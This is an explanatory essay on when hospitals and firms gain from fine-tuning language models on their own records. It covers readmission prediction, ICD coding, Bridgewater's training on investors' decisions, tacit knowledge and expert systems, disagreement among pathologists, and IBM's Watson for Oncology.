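A discharge note doesn't state whether the patient will be back in three weeks, so a model can learn to predict every word of the note without learning which details precede a return. Fine-tuning teaches the model that connection by pairing each note with what happened afterwards. This explains more than the conjecture by Jiang (2025), in a talk with the same title as the paper, that the internet lacks the specialised knowledge these tasks need. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lang1 was also pretrained on 80 billion tokens of hospital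 notes.

Pretraining makes fine-tuning more effective. With every available label, the pretrained Lang1 scored 4.71 points higher on readmission than a model that started from random weights. Pretraining on clinical notes helped most when labels were scarce. With only 100 labelled examples, Lang1 beat a Llama model adapted to published biomedical text by 17.9 points. Revolut also found that pretraining on its payment records helped most on the task with the fewest examples.

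A hospital with hundreds of thousands of labels can therefore get most of the gain by fine-tuning a small open-weight model, without pretraining its own. Model size hardly mattered either. Lang1 with 7 billion weights was only marginally better than the 1-billion version, and NYUTron, NYU Langone's 2023 model with about a ninth as many weights as the smaller Lang1, scored only slightly lower.

### Is the knowledge really local?

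Jiang and colleagues also tested Lang1 on readmission records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It scored 66.4 per cent after fine-tuning on NYU Langone's records and 67.7 per cent after fine-tuning on the Boston hospital's own, a difference small enough to be chance. Both scores are about ten points below Lang1's result in New York. The Boston task is probably harder, since fine-tuning on the hospital's own records didn't close that gap.

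This complicates the case for local training, because much of what Lang1 learned, though missing from the internet, was evidently not specific to New York. NYU Langone also had about ten times as many labelled notes as the Boston set, which may have made up for any differences between the hospitals. A small hospital might do as well with a large neighbouring hospital's model as with its own, if the neighbour would share it.

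The comparison with general models is also weaker than it looks in the table. Jiang and colleagues couldn't see the probabilities behind GPT-4o's answers, so for most tasks they asked it each question ten times and counted the replies. This allows only eleven possible scores on a yes-or-no question, and the ties make patients harder to rank. The models also worked from a single note, and fine-tuning used only its first 512 tokens, or roughly a page. Letting untrained models read the whole note made no significant difference, but a current general model could read the patient's entire history. Nobody has published a comparison on ReMedE with a general model used that way, and outsiders can't run one because the records are private. NYU Langone plans to let trusted researchers submit models for testing.

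### When the answer is already in the record

Predicting readmission is very different from finding a fact that somebody has written down. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested 14 open-weight models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients having breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. One question was whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery. The models had to find the answers in the patients' records, which were mostly in Finnish.

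Specialised models had no consistent advantage. The general Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights answered 95.3 per cent of the questions correctly. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its Gemma model, scored 92.1 per cent at 27 billion weights, compared with 92.7 per cent for the ordinary version. At 4 billion weights, the medical version scored slightly higher, at 74.5 per cent to 72.6. A Finnish-language version of Llama with 70 billion weights scored 90.6 per cent. It was tested on a reduced set of 955 questions because it couldn't process the longest records, and the shorter records were, if anything, easier.

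None of these models had trained on the hospital's own records, so the study is better evidence against buying a model because it is "medical" or "Finnish" than against local training. But the best general model was wrong only about one time in twenty, which leaves local training little room to improve on it. A hospital might still want to fix those errors, since 2.9 per cent of the model's answers contained mistakes that mattered clinically, but checking each answer against the record may be cheaper than local training.

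Public textbooks and articles raise a similar problem. In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on published literature about electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. On 534 expert-checked multiple-choice questions, the largest fine-tuned model scored 88 per cent, the same base model with retrieval scored 87, and the general model Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 82.

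However, a language model had written both the training material and the multiple-choice questions from the same literature. On 40 more complex questions that a cardiologist wrote, the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than their base models, while Claude and the models with retrieval did well. A hospital that tests its model only on questions resembling the training examples would miss this weakness.

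### Training that makes a model worse

HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, fine-tuned the same small base model twice with the same method, once for questions about pregnancy and infant care and once for questions about vaccination. Two doctors rated the answers without knowing which model had written them (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026). The pregnancy model's average rating rose from 4.07 to 4.27 out of 5, and the number of serious problems the doctors flagged fell from 14 to 7. The vaccination model's rating fell from 4.25 to 4.03, and its serious problems rose from 13 to 38. Safety concerns alone rose from 3 to 15, mostly because of bad advice on keeping vaccines cold.

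The training data probably explain much of the difference. The pregnancy model was trained on more than 36,000 questions and answers, about a third of them compiled by a doctor. The vaccination model was trained on about 9,000, of which GPT-4o generated 89 per cent from web pages and clinicians wrote none. But the two sets differed in size, quality and subject, so the study can't separate the effects of each. The doctors were also HelpMum staff, though they didn't know which answers came from its models.

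Informal tests of a model can miss serious problems. Overall, the doctors liked the vaccination model's answers as much as the original's, even though they had flagged almost three times as many serious problems in the vaccination model's answers. A hospital that asked its staff only which answers they preferred could easily adopt the more dangerous model.

### Tumour codes and survival

Fine-tuning can also help when the knowledge is public but the task needs an exact answer in a fixed form. German hospitals must assign each tumour a code from ICD-10, an international list of diagnoses. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on more than 500,000 questions and answers made from public code catalogues. They tested the models on 2,024 short diagnoses from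 the University Medical Center Mainz.

The models chose exactly the right code in 1.4 to 24 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and in 41 to 58 per cent afterwards. The best possible score was about 70 per cent, because many descriptions left out information needed to choose the code, such as whether the tumour was malignant. Putting five worked examples into the instructions changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +4.3 points, far less than fine-tuning did. Lenz and colleagues did not test retrieval from the catalogues, the obvious alternative, or any closed general model.

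Hospital data would probably have added more. Lenz and colleagues cite work by Kreuzthaler and colleagues in which a program coded a diagnosis by finding similar ones that already had codes. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.55 or 0.61, depending on the language model, when it could search only public catalogues, and 0.86 or 0.87 with millions of coded diagnoses from real records. The records show what doctors actually write rather than the official terms in the catalogues.

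Predicting survival is closer to Lang1's kind of task, because the outcome is not yet known when the note is written. *Investigating fine-tuning versus zero-shot learning for general large language models* covers 59,800 patients at BC Cancer in Canada. The models had to predict from the first consultation note whether a patient would be alive five years later. Llama models did poorly without fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned one reached an AUROC of 90.5 per cent, but much smaller language models trained on the same notes did about as well. The gain came from training on labelled outcomes, which a hospital could have done without a large model.

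### How old are the rivals?

Many of these studies compared an institution's own model with general models that their developers have since replaced, or with small ones that were never the best available.

| Task | Strongest general model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five hospital predictions, New York | DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Local model well ahead on four, slightly ahead on deaths |
| Electrocardiogram questions | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | Fine-tuned model ahead on multiple choice, behind on complex questions |
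| Emergency triage | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Fine-tuned model ahead on urgency, behind on diagnoses |
| German tumour codes | Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | Fine-tuned models ahead |
| Nigerian health advice | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Fine-tuned model ahead on pregnancy, behind on vaccination |

*HealMed* (2026) tested general models on medical questions in nine languages. One of its tests, BioNLI, measures reasoning about biomedical text. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78 per cent on it in English and 71 per cent in Zulu, while DeepSeek-V3, an older open-weight model, scored 77 per cent in English and 49 per cent in Zulu. The newer model's advantage was mostly in Zulu, which has less text for models to learn from. This weakens the case for building a separate medical model for each language.

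Such scores don't show whether a current general model could predict readmissions. Several models that did well on medical exam questions did badly on ReMedE. A general model that was better at reading the notes would probably narrow Lang1's lead, since the notes contain some relevant signs that a doctor could point to. But it would still need to be given figures on how often a particular insurer refuses a particular kind of claim.

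### The cost of keeping up

An institution that fine-tunes an existing model has to decide what to do each time a better base model appears. Computing is often a small part of the cost of retraining. Lenz and colleagues needed 96 hours on one graphics processor to train a model with 8 billion weights, and 508 hours on two processors for one with 70 billion. They made five passes through the training data, but the larger model performed best after the first, so about 100 hours would have been enough for it.

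Staff time costs more. Even with the old labels available, staff still have to choose the new base model, adjust the training settings, test the result and have it approved again. Renting a general model doesn't avoid all of this work, because the supplier also replaces its models and a careful hospital would test each new one.

A model pretrained from scratch is harder to upgrade. Lang1 has no outside base model to swap for a better one, so NYU Langone would have to repeat the month of pretraining or start again from an open-weight model. Jiang and colleagues found that starting from an open-weight model costs less, but the resulting model stops improving sooner.

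Whether the expense pays off depends heavily on how much text the model processes. Lehman and colleagues compared a small clinical model with a larger general one that performed about as well. The small model was cheaper to run, but it had to process about 40 billion tokens before the savings covered the cost of pretraining it. That is half of all the clinical text that NYU Langone collected in twenty years. A large hospital could process that much by running several tasks on every note, but a small one probably couldn't before the model was out of date. Fine-tuning with LoRA pays off after far fewer tokens.

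### When local training pays

The clearest gains come when the model predicts an outcome that the institution records and the public never sees, such as readmissions and refused claims in hospitals or loan defaults in banks. These records also supply many labels that nobody has to write by hand. An institution's own model has less of an advantage when experts must label each case. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* notes that fine-tuning still needs many such labels, which are hard to get in medicine, and that general models may have the advantage when there are few. HelpMum's vaccination model shows the danger of making up for a shortage of expert labels with unchecked machine-written answers.

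The task should also be narrow, so that it matters little if the model loses other abilities. The task should change slowly, too. Even readmission prediction changes somewhat over time, and Lang1 did worse on notes from 2024 than on notes from the years it was trained on. If an insurer rewrites its rules, a claims model could become obsolete immediately. The institution also needs enough cases to justify the work of building the model and keeping it current.

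A hospital can check cheaply whether it meets these conditions. It can give the best current general model a few hundred of its own past cases, with good instructions and the relevant documents, and compare the answers with the outcomes or its specialists' decisions. If the general model is nearly always right, fine-tuning can add little. If it fails, the hospital can fine-tune a small open-weight model on the same task before considering anything larger.

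The cancer centre that wants to sort scan reports falls in between. Most reports say fairly plainly whether a tumour has grown, and a current general model should read those well. Local training can help more with hedged phrases, because their meaning depends on habits the centre's radiologists share and may never have written down.

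## Can training capture judgement that experts cannot put into words?

Tacit expertise is skill that a specialist uses reliably but can't fully state as rules. Much of the case for fine-tuning depends on whether a model can learn this skill. If radiologists can't write down how they read a hedged phrase, perhaps a model can still learn it from thousands of reports they have labelled. Bridgewater has published a fairly direct test of this idea, which is much older than language models.

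### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist stays upright without knowing how, and may even have a completely wrong idea of how. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face while relying on hundreds of details they don't notice. British police tried to recover such details from witnesses with a file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the assembled picture could serve only as one clue among others. Polanyi thought that doctors recognise diseases in much the same way. Students can't use a textbook's list of symptoms until they have practised at the bedside.

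He did not think tacit knowledge must stay hidden forever. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, even though the skilled person could never have described them.

The sociologist Harry Collins separates three kinds of tacit knowledge, which he sets out in Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*:

- Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason. People keep secrets, or don't realise what a newcomer needs to know.
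- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living or working in that group. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, gives the example of riding a bicycle through traffic, which takes more than balance.

Collins argues that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but nobody can yet foresee how to do so for collective tacit knowledge. Most skills mix all three. For instance, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but in his view it can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

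The cancer centre's hedged phrases probably involve a similar mixture. One radiologist may write "attention on follow-up" only when she is worried and may never have thought to mention it. The centre could learn that by asking her. But the department's sense of how much growth can be ignored is closer to the baker's standard, and it may shift as staff and treatments change.

### Why expert systems stalled

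In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to put expertise into computers by asking experts for their rules and writing them into programs called expert systems. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed blood infections from test results. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field, believed that experts work by rules of thumb that have become automatic, like the steps for tying a shoelace. The engineer's job was to draw these rules out of the expert.

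The experts often couldn't supply the rules. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe how experts responded when Feigenbaum suggested a rule they seemed to be following. The expert would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't really true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". By 1986 Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, in *Expert Systems*, were comparing the results of real projects with what they called unrealistic expectations.

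Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart thought that Feigenbaum had the order of learning backwards. A new driver follows a rule, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour. With practice, the driver listens to the engine instead, and eventually sees what to do without working it out. If they are right, an expert pressed to state rules can only offer the ones that beginners use, and a program built from those rules will behave like a beginner.

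Fine-tuning avoids this dispute because it uses the experts' decisions, whether or not rules produced them. In another essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus had already pointed out that a neural network could learn to map situations to actions without anyone giving it rules derived from a theory of the field.

### The argument for training on decisions

Bridgewater's researchers make the modern version of this argument in Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

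1. Instructions can carry only what an expert can put into words.
2. An expert's decisions also depend on knowledge that the expert can't put into words.
3. A model trained on enough of those decisions can make similar ones on new cases.
4. So training can give a model judgement that instructions can't.

The claim about instructions is weaker than it looks, because how much an instruction conveys depends on who receives it. Polanyi noted that every definition leaves a gap for the listener to bridge. A current general model can make good use of the instruction "Ignore threats that no serious investor would act on", which would have been useless to an expert system. Instructions can also convey more than the expert's explanations by including past decisions as examples.

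There is good evidence that people's decisions draw on knowledge that their explanations leave out. Polanyi describes experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. A researcher could have found the pattern from their reactions alone, but would have been misled by their answers.

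Whether a language model can find such a pattern in an institution's records is a question for experiment.

### Bridgewater's six tasks

In June 2026, AIA Labs, the AI research group at Bridgewater, a very large hedge fund, published results from a project with Thinking Machines Lab. The start-up, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models.

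The project covered six tasks from an investor's day:

- deciding whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals the direction of future interest rates
- deciding whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- deciding whether a research document contains fresh analysis or only recurring boilerplate (standard text), and finding the last page of any fresh analysis
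- finding where the boilerplate begins in a document
- finding where the boilerplate begins in an email.

Su and colleagues report that investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. In one example, the investors marked as irrelevant an article about Donald Trump's insistence that Greenland was his, but marked as relevant an article about his threat of new tariffs on China. Both articles concern geopolitics, but the investors thought that markets would take only the tariff threat seriously.

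Bridgewater first tried general models with instructions that only stated each task. Its experts then wrote more detailed instructions. The scores below are the share of answers that matched the investors' own, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Release | Plain instructions (%) | Expert instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 47.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 50.1 | 74.3 |
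| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 47.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 48.5 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 45.6 | 78.0 |

No general model reached 80 per cent, the level the investors said they would need to trust a system in their daily work. Software that automatically searches for better instructions didn't help further.

Even so, the experts put a great deal into words. Their instructions raised the average score by 29 points. Some of that gain may have come from describing the tasks more clearly, but some of it was expertise. The experts noticed that a small company's stock market listing is relevant to finance but of little interest to an investor who studies whole economies, so they replaced the two labels, relevant and irrelevant, with three: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. The general models sorted articles better as a result. In Collins's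 terms, this knowledge was relational, and the experts could state it once somebody had a reason to ask.

Bridgewater has unusual practice at putting judgement into writing. *桥水的“AI改革”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how the founder, Ray Dalio, made it a rule to write down the reasoning behind every trade. The firm has done this for nearly 50 years and has turned the results into an expert system that both people and machines can read. Either its investors can explain a trade better than they can explain why they skipped a headline, or nobody had asked them about headlines before.

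### Wrong labels and disputed examples

Bridgewater first bought labels from outside contractors who were not investors. Models trained on these labels did poorly. When the researchers read a model's written reasoning, they found that the model was often right and the label wrong.

Having investors check every label would have been expensive, so the researchers looked for the doubtful ones. They trained a model on the contractors' labels and then ran it on the same documents. If its output still differed from a label it had been trained to reproduce, either the document was hard or the label was wrong. The researchers sent only those documents to the investors and kept a separate set for the final test.

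This works well for scattered mistakes. If a contractor misjudged one central bank speech but got 50 similar ones right, the model would follow the 50 and flag the mistaken label. It would miss mistakes that the contractors made consistently. If they had labelled every small listing as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, so the two would have agreed and no investor would have seen the error. A hospital that copied the scheme could guard against this by also sending its specialists a random sample of the undisputed labels.

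### The training recipe

Bridgewater fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 235 billion weights. The researchers first used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The model improved greatly but still scored below 80 per cent, so they made three changes.

Su and colleagues gave the model a batch of examples from one task, then a batch from the next, in rotation, instead of mixing all six tasks in each batch. They credit this order with a 12.1 per cent improvement in accuracy over mixed batches.

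They also changed the formula that training tries to increase, adopting a method called CISPO. Under CISPO, each token in an answer contributes

clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) × A × log p

Here p is the token's current probability and, as in GRPO, ρ is the probability ratio and A is the advantage. Training treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number, so a token that reaches a limit still contributes to the update, whereas the usual clipping in GRPO can remove its contribution. "Asymmetric" clipping means that ε₁ and ε₂ differ. This change improved accuracy by 10.1 per cent.

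Finally, they used on-policy distillation, in which a second model, the teacher, guides the one in training. The model in training writes its own answers and loses some of its reward when its probabilities drift from the teacher's. The teacher was an earlier copy of the same model. Every 20 steps, the researchers replaced it with the latest version if that version had scored higher on the validation examples than any before it. This gave a further 3.1 per cent improvement over using the untrained base model as the teacher throughout.

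These gains can't be added together, because the researchers measured them by ablation, which means removing one part from the finished recipe and seeing how far the score falls. Removing either the rotation of tasks or CISPO would have left the fine-tuned model with a lower score than the best general model. So a hospital whose first attempt at fine-tuning fails can't conclude that its specialists' judgement is impossible to learn.

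### How much of the judgement did the model learn?

The finished model agreed with the investors 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.2 per cent for GPT-5.5, the best general model tested. It therefore made 15.3 errors per 100 answers instead of 21.8, a reduction of 29.8 per cent. It also cost 13.8 times less to run, not counting the cost of the labels and the experiments.

This is decent evidence that a model can learn something from experts' decisions that the same experts had failed to convey in instructions, since they had a strong reason to try and did so with five general models. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge could not be put into words. With another month of work, the experts might have put more of it into words, as they had already done with the idea of an article that is relevant but uninteresting.

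Three of the six tasks also consist largely of finding boilerplate. A model that gets better at those has learned which parts of a document Bridgewater's staff treat as boilerplate, which is useful but isn't what most people mean by an investor's judgement. An average over all six tasks doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tasks that need more taste.

The scores measure agreement with Bridgewater's investors about what to read, not investment returns. An article that everyone at the firm ignores may still turn out to matter. Bridgewater's own version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* calls this kind of sorting one of the simplest tasks that the firm's analysts perform. The firm's larger aim is an "artificial investor" that can match its people at everything they do. Deciding what to buy is much harder to learn from records, because a firm makes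 far fewer such decisions and luck affects how each one turns out.

The Decoder points out in *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* that both companies ran the comparison themselves and have an interest in its outcome. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab earns its revenue from Tinker.

### The general models released since

Su and colleagues argue that newer general models are not improving quickly at these tasks, but their figures are less clear. GPT gained 2.4 points between two versions released seven weeks apart, a pace that would bring it level with the fine-tuned model in under five months. Claude Opus gained only 0.8 points in sixteen weeks and would need more than two years at that pace. Two versions of each model are far too few to tell which pace is the better guide.

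Much stronger general models have come out since June 2026, and Bridgewater does not seem to have published their scores on its six tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) still listed financial judgement among its customers' successes in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on another financial test, Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, with 69 per cent, just ahead of Gemini 4 Neon. That test covers a financial analyst's research tasks, so the score does not show whether Fable would agree with Bridgewater's investors about a headline.

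A fair new comparison would test the latest models with the expert instructions and a few dozen of the investors' own decisions as examples. It would also use a newer base model for fine-tuning, since Qwen3-235B is no longer recent.

### Choices without reasons

A label records what an expert chose but not why. Bridgewater's investors dismissed the Greenland article because they didn't expect markets to take the threat seriously. A model could match that label by learning to ignore Greenland, and no test on similar articles would catch the mistake. If a dispute over Greenland later began to move share prices, the investors would change their minds at once, but the model might still dismiss articles about it.

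An institution could ask its experts to write a reason beside each label. This would help where the reasons are sound, but people can be confidently wrong about how they reach their decisions, which is the problem that made expert systems fail. Testing the model on altered cases is probably safer. The cancer centre could take a report that its model sorts correctly, change only the detail that ought to matter, and see whether the answer changes. It could then change something that ought not to matter, such as the order of the sentences, and check that the answer stays the same.

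A general model that follows written instructions can also rely on the wrong detail, but a bad instruction is easier to find and remove.

### What the records leave out

Polanyi describes how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice. Fuchs recognised the man only when they showed him a film of the man walking. A model trained only on photographs could not learn to recognise that walk, however many photographs there were, because they don't contain it.

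In many medical cases, the notes leave out some of what the doctor relied on. A doctor who taps a patient's chest to find fluid relies on both touch and sound, but the notes may record only "dull at left base". An oncologist may decide against a harsh treatment because of how the patient walked into the room or what a daughter said in the corridor. A model trained on the notes would have the decision but not its cause, and might learn to link the decision to something else in the notes, such as the patient's age.

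Hospitals can record more of what doctors see and hear. Many of the base models on Tinker now accept images, and some accept sound, so a hospital could train a model on stethoscope recordings instead of doctors' summaries of them. Touch is harder to capture, and recording every conversation with a patient would seriously intrude on privacy. It is easier to choose tasks for which the expert's evidence is already on file. Bridgewater did this, perhaps unintentionally. Its investors and its model read the same documents, though the investors also knew what their colleagues had been discussing that week.

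Collins's collective knowledge raises a further difficulty because the group that holds it keeps changing after a model's training ends. Language is a standard example of such knowledge, and language models have become fluent without anyone giving them the rules, so a group's habits evidently leave enough traces in text for a model to imitate them. But after training, new radiologists join the cancer centre, a new drug makes small changes on a scan more important, and "attention on follow-up" slowly comes to mean something else. The staff pick up the new meaning as they talk to each other, while the model keeps the old one.

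### Experts who disagree

The argument for training on decisions also assumes that experts share a settled judgement for the model to learn. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists, who each examined 60 breast biopsies, with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the consensus on 96 per cent of invasive cancers, but on only 48 per cent of cases of atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it.

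Pathologists also disagreed with their own earlier diagnoses. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Jackson and colleagues had 49 pathologists review the same slides twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists gave the same diagnosis both times for 92 per cent of invasive cancers but only 53 per cent of cases of atypia.

Disagreement of this kind makes a model's score harder to interpret. Suppose each radiologist at the cancer centre matches the department's consensus on 90 per cent of reports, and their mistakes are independent. With two possible labels, two radiologists agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of reports. A model that had learned the consensus perfectly would score 90 per cent against one radiologist's labels, so a model that scored 97 per cent would be copying that radiologist's mistakes.

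Bridgewater does not report how often two of its investors agree about the same document, so the model's 84.7 per cent is hard to interpret. If two investors agree 85 per cent of the time, the model agrees with an investor about as often as another investor would, but if they agree 98 per cent of the time, it agrees much less often.

Random labelling errors do less harm in training than in testing, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. A model trained on many inconsistent labels can therefore be more consistent than the people who supplied them. An institution can also have several experts label each difficult case and train the model on the share who chose each label. If three of five radiologists saw progression in a report, for example, it would be labelled 60 per cent rather than yes.

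Averaging doesn't work when experts differ on principle. If half the department treats a small new nodule as progression and the other half prefers to wait for the next scan, a model trained on everyone's labels will learn a compromise that no radiologist holds. More labels won't resolve the disagreement, so the centre has to choose a policy. IBM faced a version of this problem with Watson for Oncology, which learned its treatment recommendations from doctors at a single cancer centre.

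## Whose judgement does the model learn, and what if that judgement is wrong?

A model fine-tuned on specialists' decisions learns to predict what those specialists would decide, and the training data often isn't enough to tell whether they decided well. The cancer centre's labels record what its radiologists concluded from each report, and Bridgewater's record what its investors thought worth reading. NYU Langone's readmission labels instead record what happened to the patient afterwards.

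### Agreement and correctness

Suppose the cancer centre learns from later scans and biopsies which of 1,000 reports really described a progressing cancer. The radiologists were right about 900 of the reports, and the model agreed with the radiologists on 850. The model may have been right about as few as 750 or as many as 950.

Each report has only two possible answers, so when the model and the radiologists disagree, as they do on 150 reports, one of them must be right. If the radiologists are right in all 150 cases, the model is right about 750 reports, compared with their 900. If the disagreements include all 100 of the radiologists' mistakes, the model corrects those, is wrong on the other 50, and is right about 950 reports. A model that corrects k of the radiologists' mistakes is right about 750 + 2k reports. If the disagreements were spread at random across the reports, k would be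 15 and the model would be right about 780 reports, or 78 per cent.

A model that agreed with the radiologists on every report would get 900 of them right. To do better, it would have to disagree with the radiologists where they are wrong, and a test that measures agreement would count each of those corrections as an error. Training may keep the model from learning one radiologist's careless slips, but the model learns any mistake that the whole department makes.

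### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre, agreed in 2012 to train the program, and IBM began selling it in Asia a few years later.

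*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) describes Watson as a mixture of text-reading software, limited machine learning and knowledge that experts had selected. Watson was not a fine-tuned language model, and its recommendations came from Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT that Scientific American reprinted, describes one training session. Three oncologists met with five IBM engineers to decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancers that persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist pointed out that they did not have a trial to support every choice, but they still had to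 pick colours.

This training did not depend on how long patients survived. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that long experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial, and that doctors who rarely see a particular cancer should be able to draw on it. That is a fair defence, provided users know whose experience they are getting. But at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a medical director was telling patients that Watson amounted to a worldwide consultation.

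STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*, published in July 2018, described slides that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented to colleagues a year earlier. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, or patients they had invented. They had used only 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about the numbers. Some recommendations departed from national guidelines. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital couldn't use the product for most cases.

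IBM replied that it had released 11 updates in the past year, including national guidelines for several cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab case was part of system testing and involved no real patient. The slides do not mention harm to any patient. The centre also defended the use of invented cases. It had started with real records in 2014, but IBM concluded that training on old records would teach the system old treatments and reflect only the choices doctors happened to make.

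This defence raises a real problem that also affects fine-tuning. A model trained on ten years of decisions will learn some treatments that doctors have since abandoned. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, said that a single conference presentation had changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week. But inventing the cases let one or two people control both the questions and the answers.

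A hospital that fine-tuned a model today would probably use thousands of real decisions by many doctors, which would avoid the worst of this. But the model would still learn one institution's preferences, and these would be harder to inspect than Watson's because nobody would have deliberately chosen each one. The risk is greatest for models that choose treatments. Woollie only sorts reports by what they record about a cancer, which should vary less between countries than treatment choices do.

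### Why hospitals abroad disagreed with Watson

Most published research on Watson measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matched that of a group of specialists. Wu and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, only one of them American, and reported concordance ranging from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent. The 23.2 per cent figure comes from 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, and the 95.83 per cent figure from 24 ovarian cancer patients in China. The review also lists a result below its stated range, 11.9 per cent for 42 stomach cancer patients.

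The measured agreement between Watson and doctors depends heavily on whether an orange treatment counts as a match. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson with the cancer team at a Korean hospital. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) did the same at a hospital in Beijing. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey chose treatments without seeing Watson's advice. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined earlier results.

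| Study | Cancer | Green only (%) | Green or orange (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, South Korea | Stomach | 41.5 | 87.7 |
| Yao and colleagues, China | Lung | 3.0 | 73.3 |
| McNamara and colleagues, United States | Breast | 78.5 | 87.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, combined | Several | 52.7 | 81.5 |

Treatment dates and drug approvals mostly explain the Beijing hospital's 3 per cent. The hospital treated its 165 patients between 2014 and 2018, but Yao and colleagues used a 2019 version of Watson. That version often recommended immunotherapy drugs that Chinese regulators had not approved when the patients needed them. Another 28 patients had received icotinib or nedaplatin, which China had approved but the United States had not. When Yao and colleagues counted these drugs as equivalent to similar American ones, concordance rose from 73.3 to 90.3 per cent.

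In the Korean study, half of the 38 disagreements with Watson's green option arose because the hospital's team gave patients the drug S-1 after surgery, as is routine in Korea. Three patients refused the recommended drugs because national insurance did not cover them. Wu and colleagues found lower agreement for patients over about 70 in several studies, and the New Jersey oncologists noticed in pilot tests that Watson recommended more aggressive treatment for older women than they would.

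Low concordance therefore doesn't show that Watson was wrong, since both treatments can be reasonable, or the local doctors may be the ones in error. In other cases Watson was out of date. When Korean insurance began to pay for newer biologic drugs for advanced colorectal cancer, doctors at one hospital switched to them while Watson still favoured older chemotherapy, and concordance fell from 64.2 to 20.3 per cent. Someone has to read the individual disagreements to tell this case from the icotinib cases, because the percentage alone can't distinguish them.

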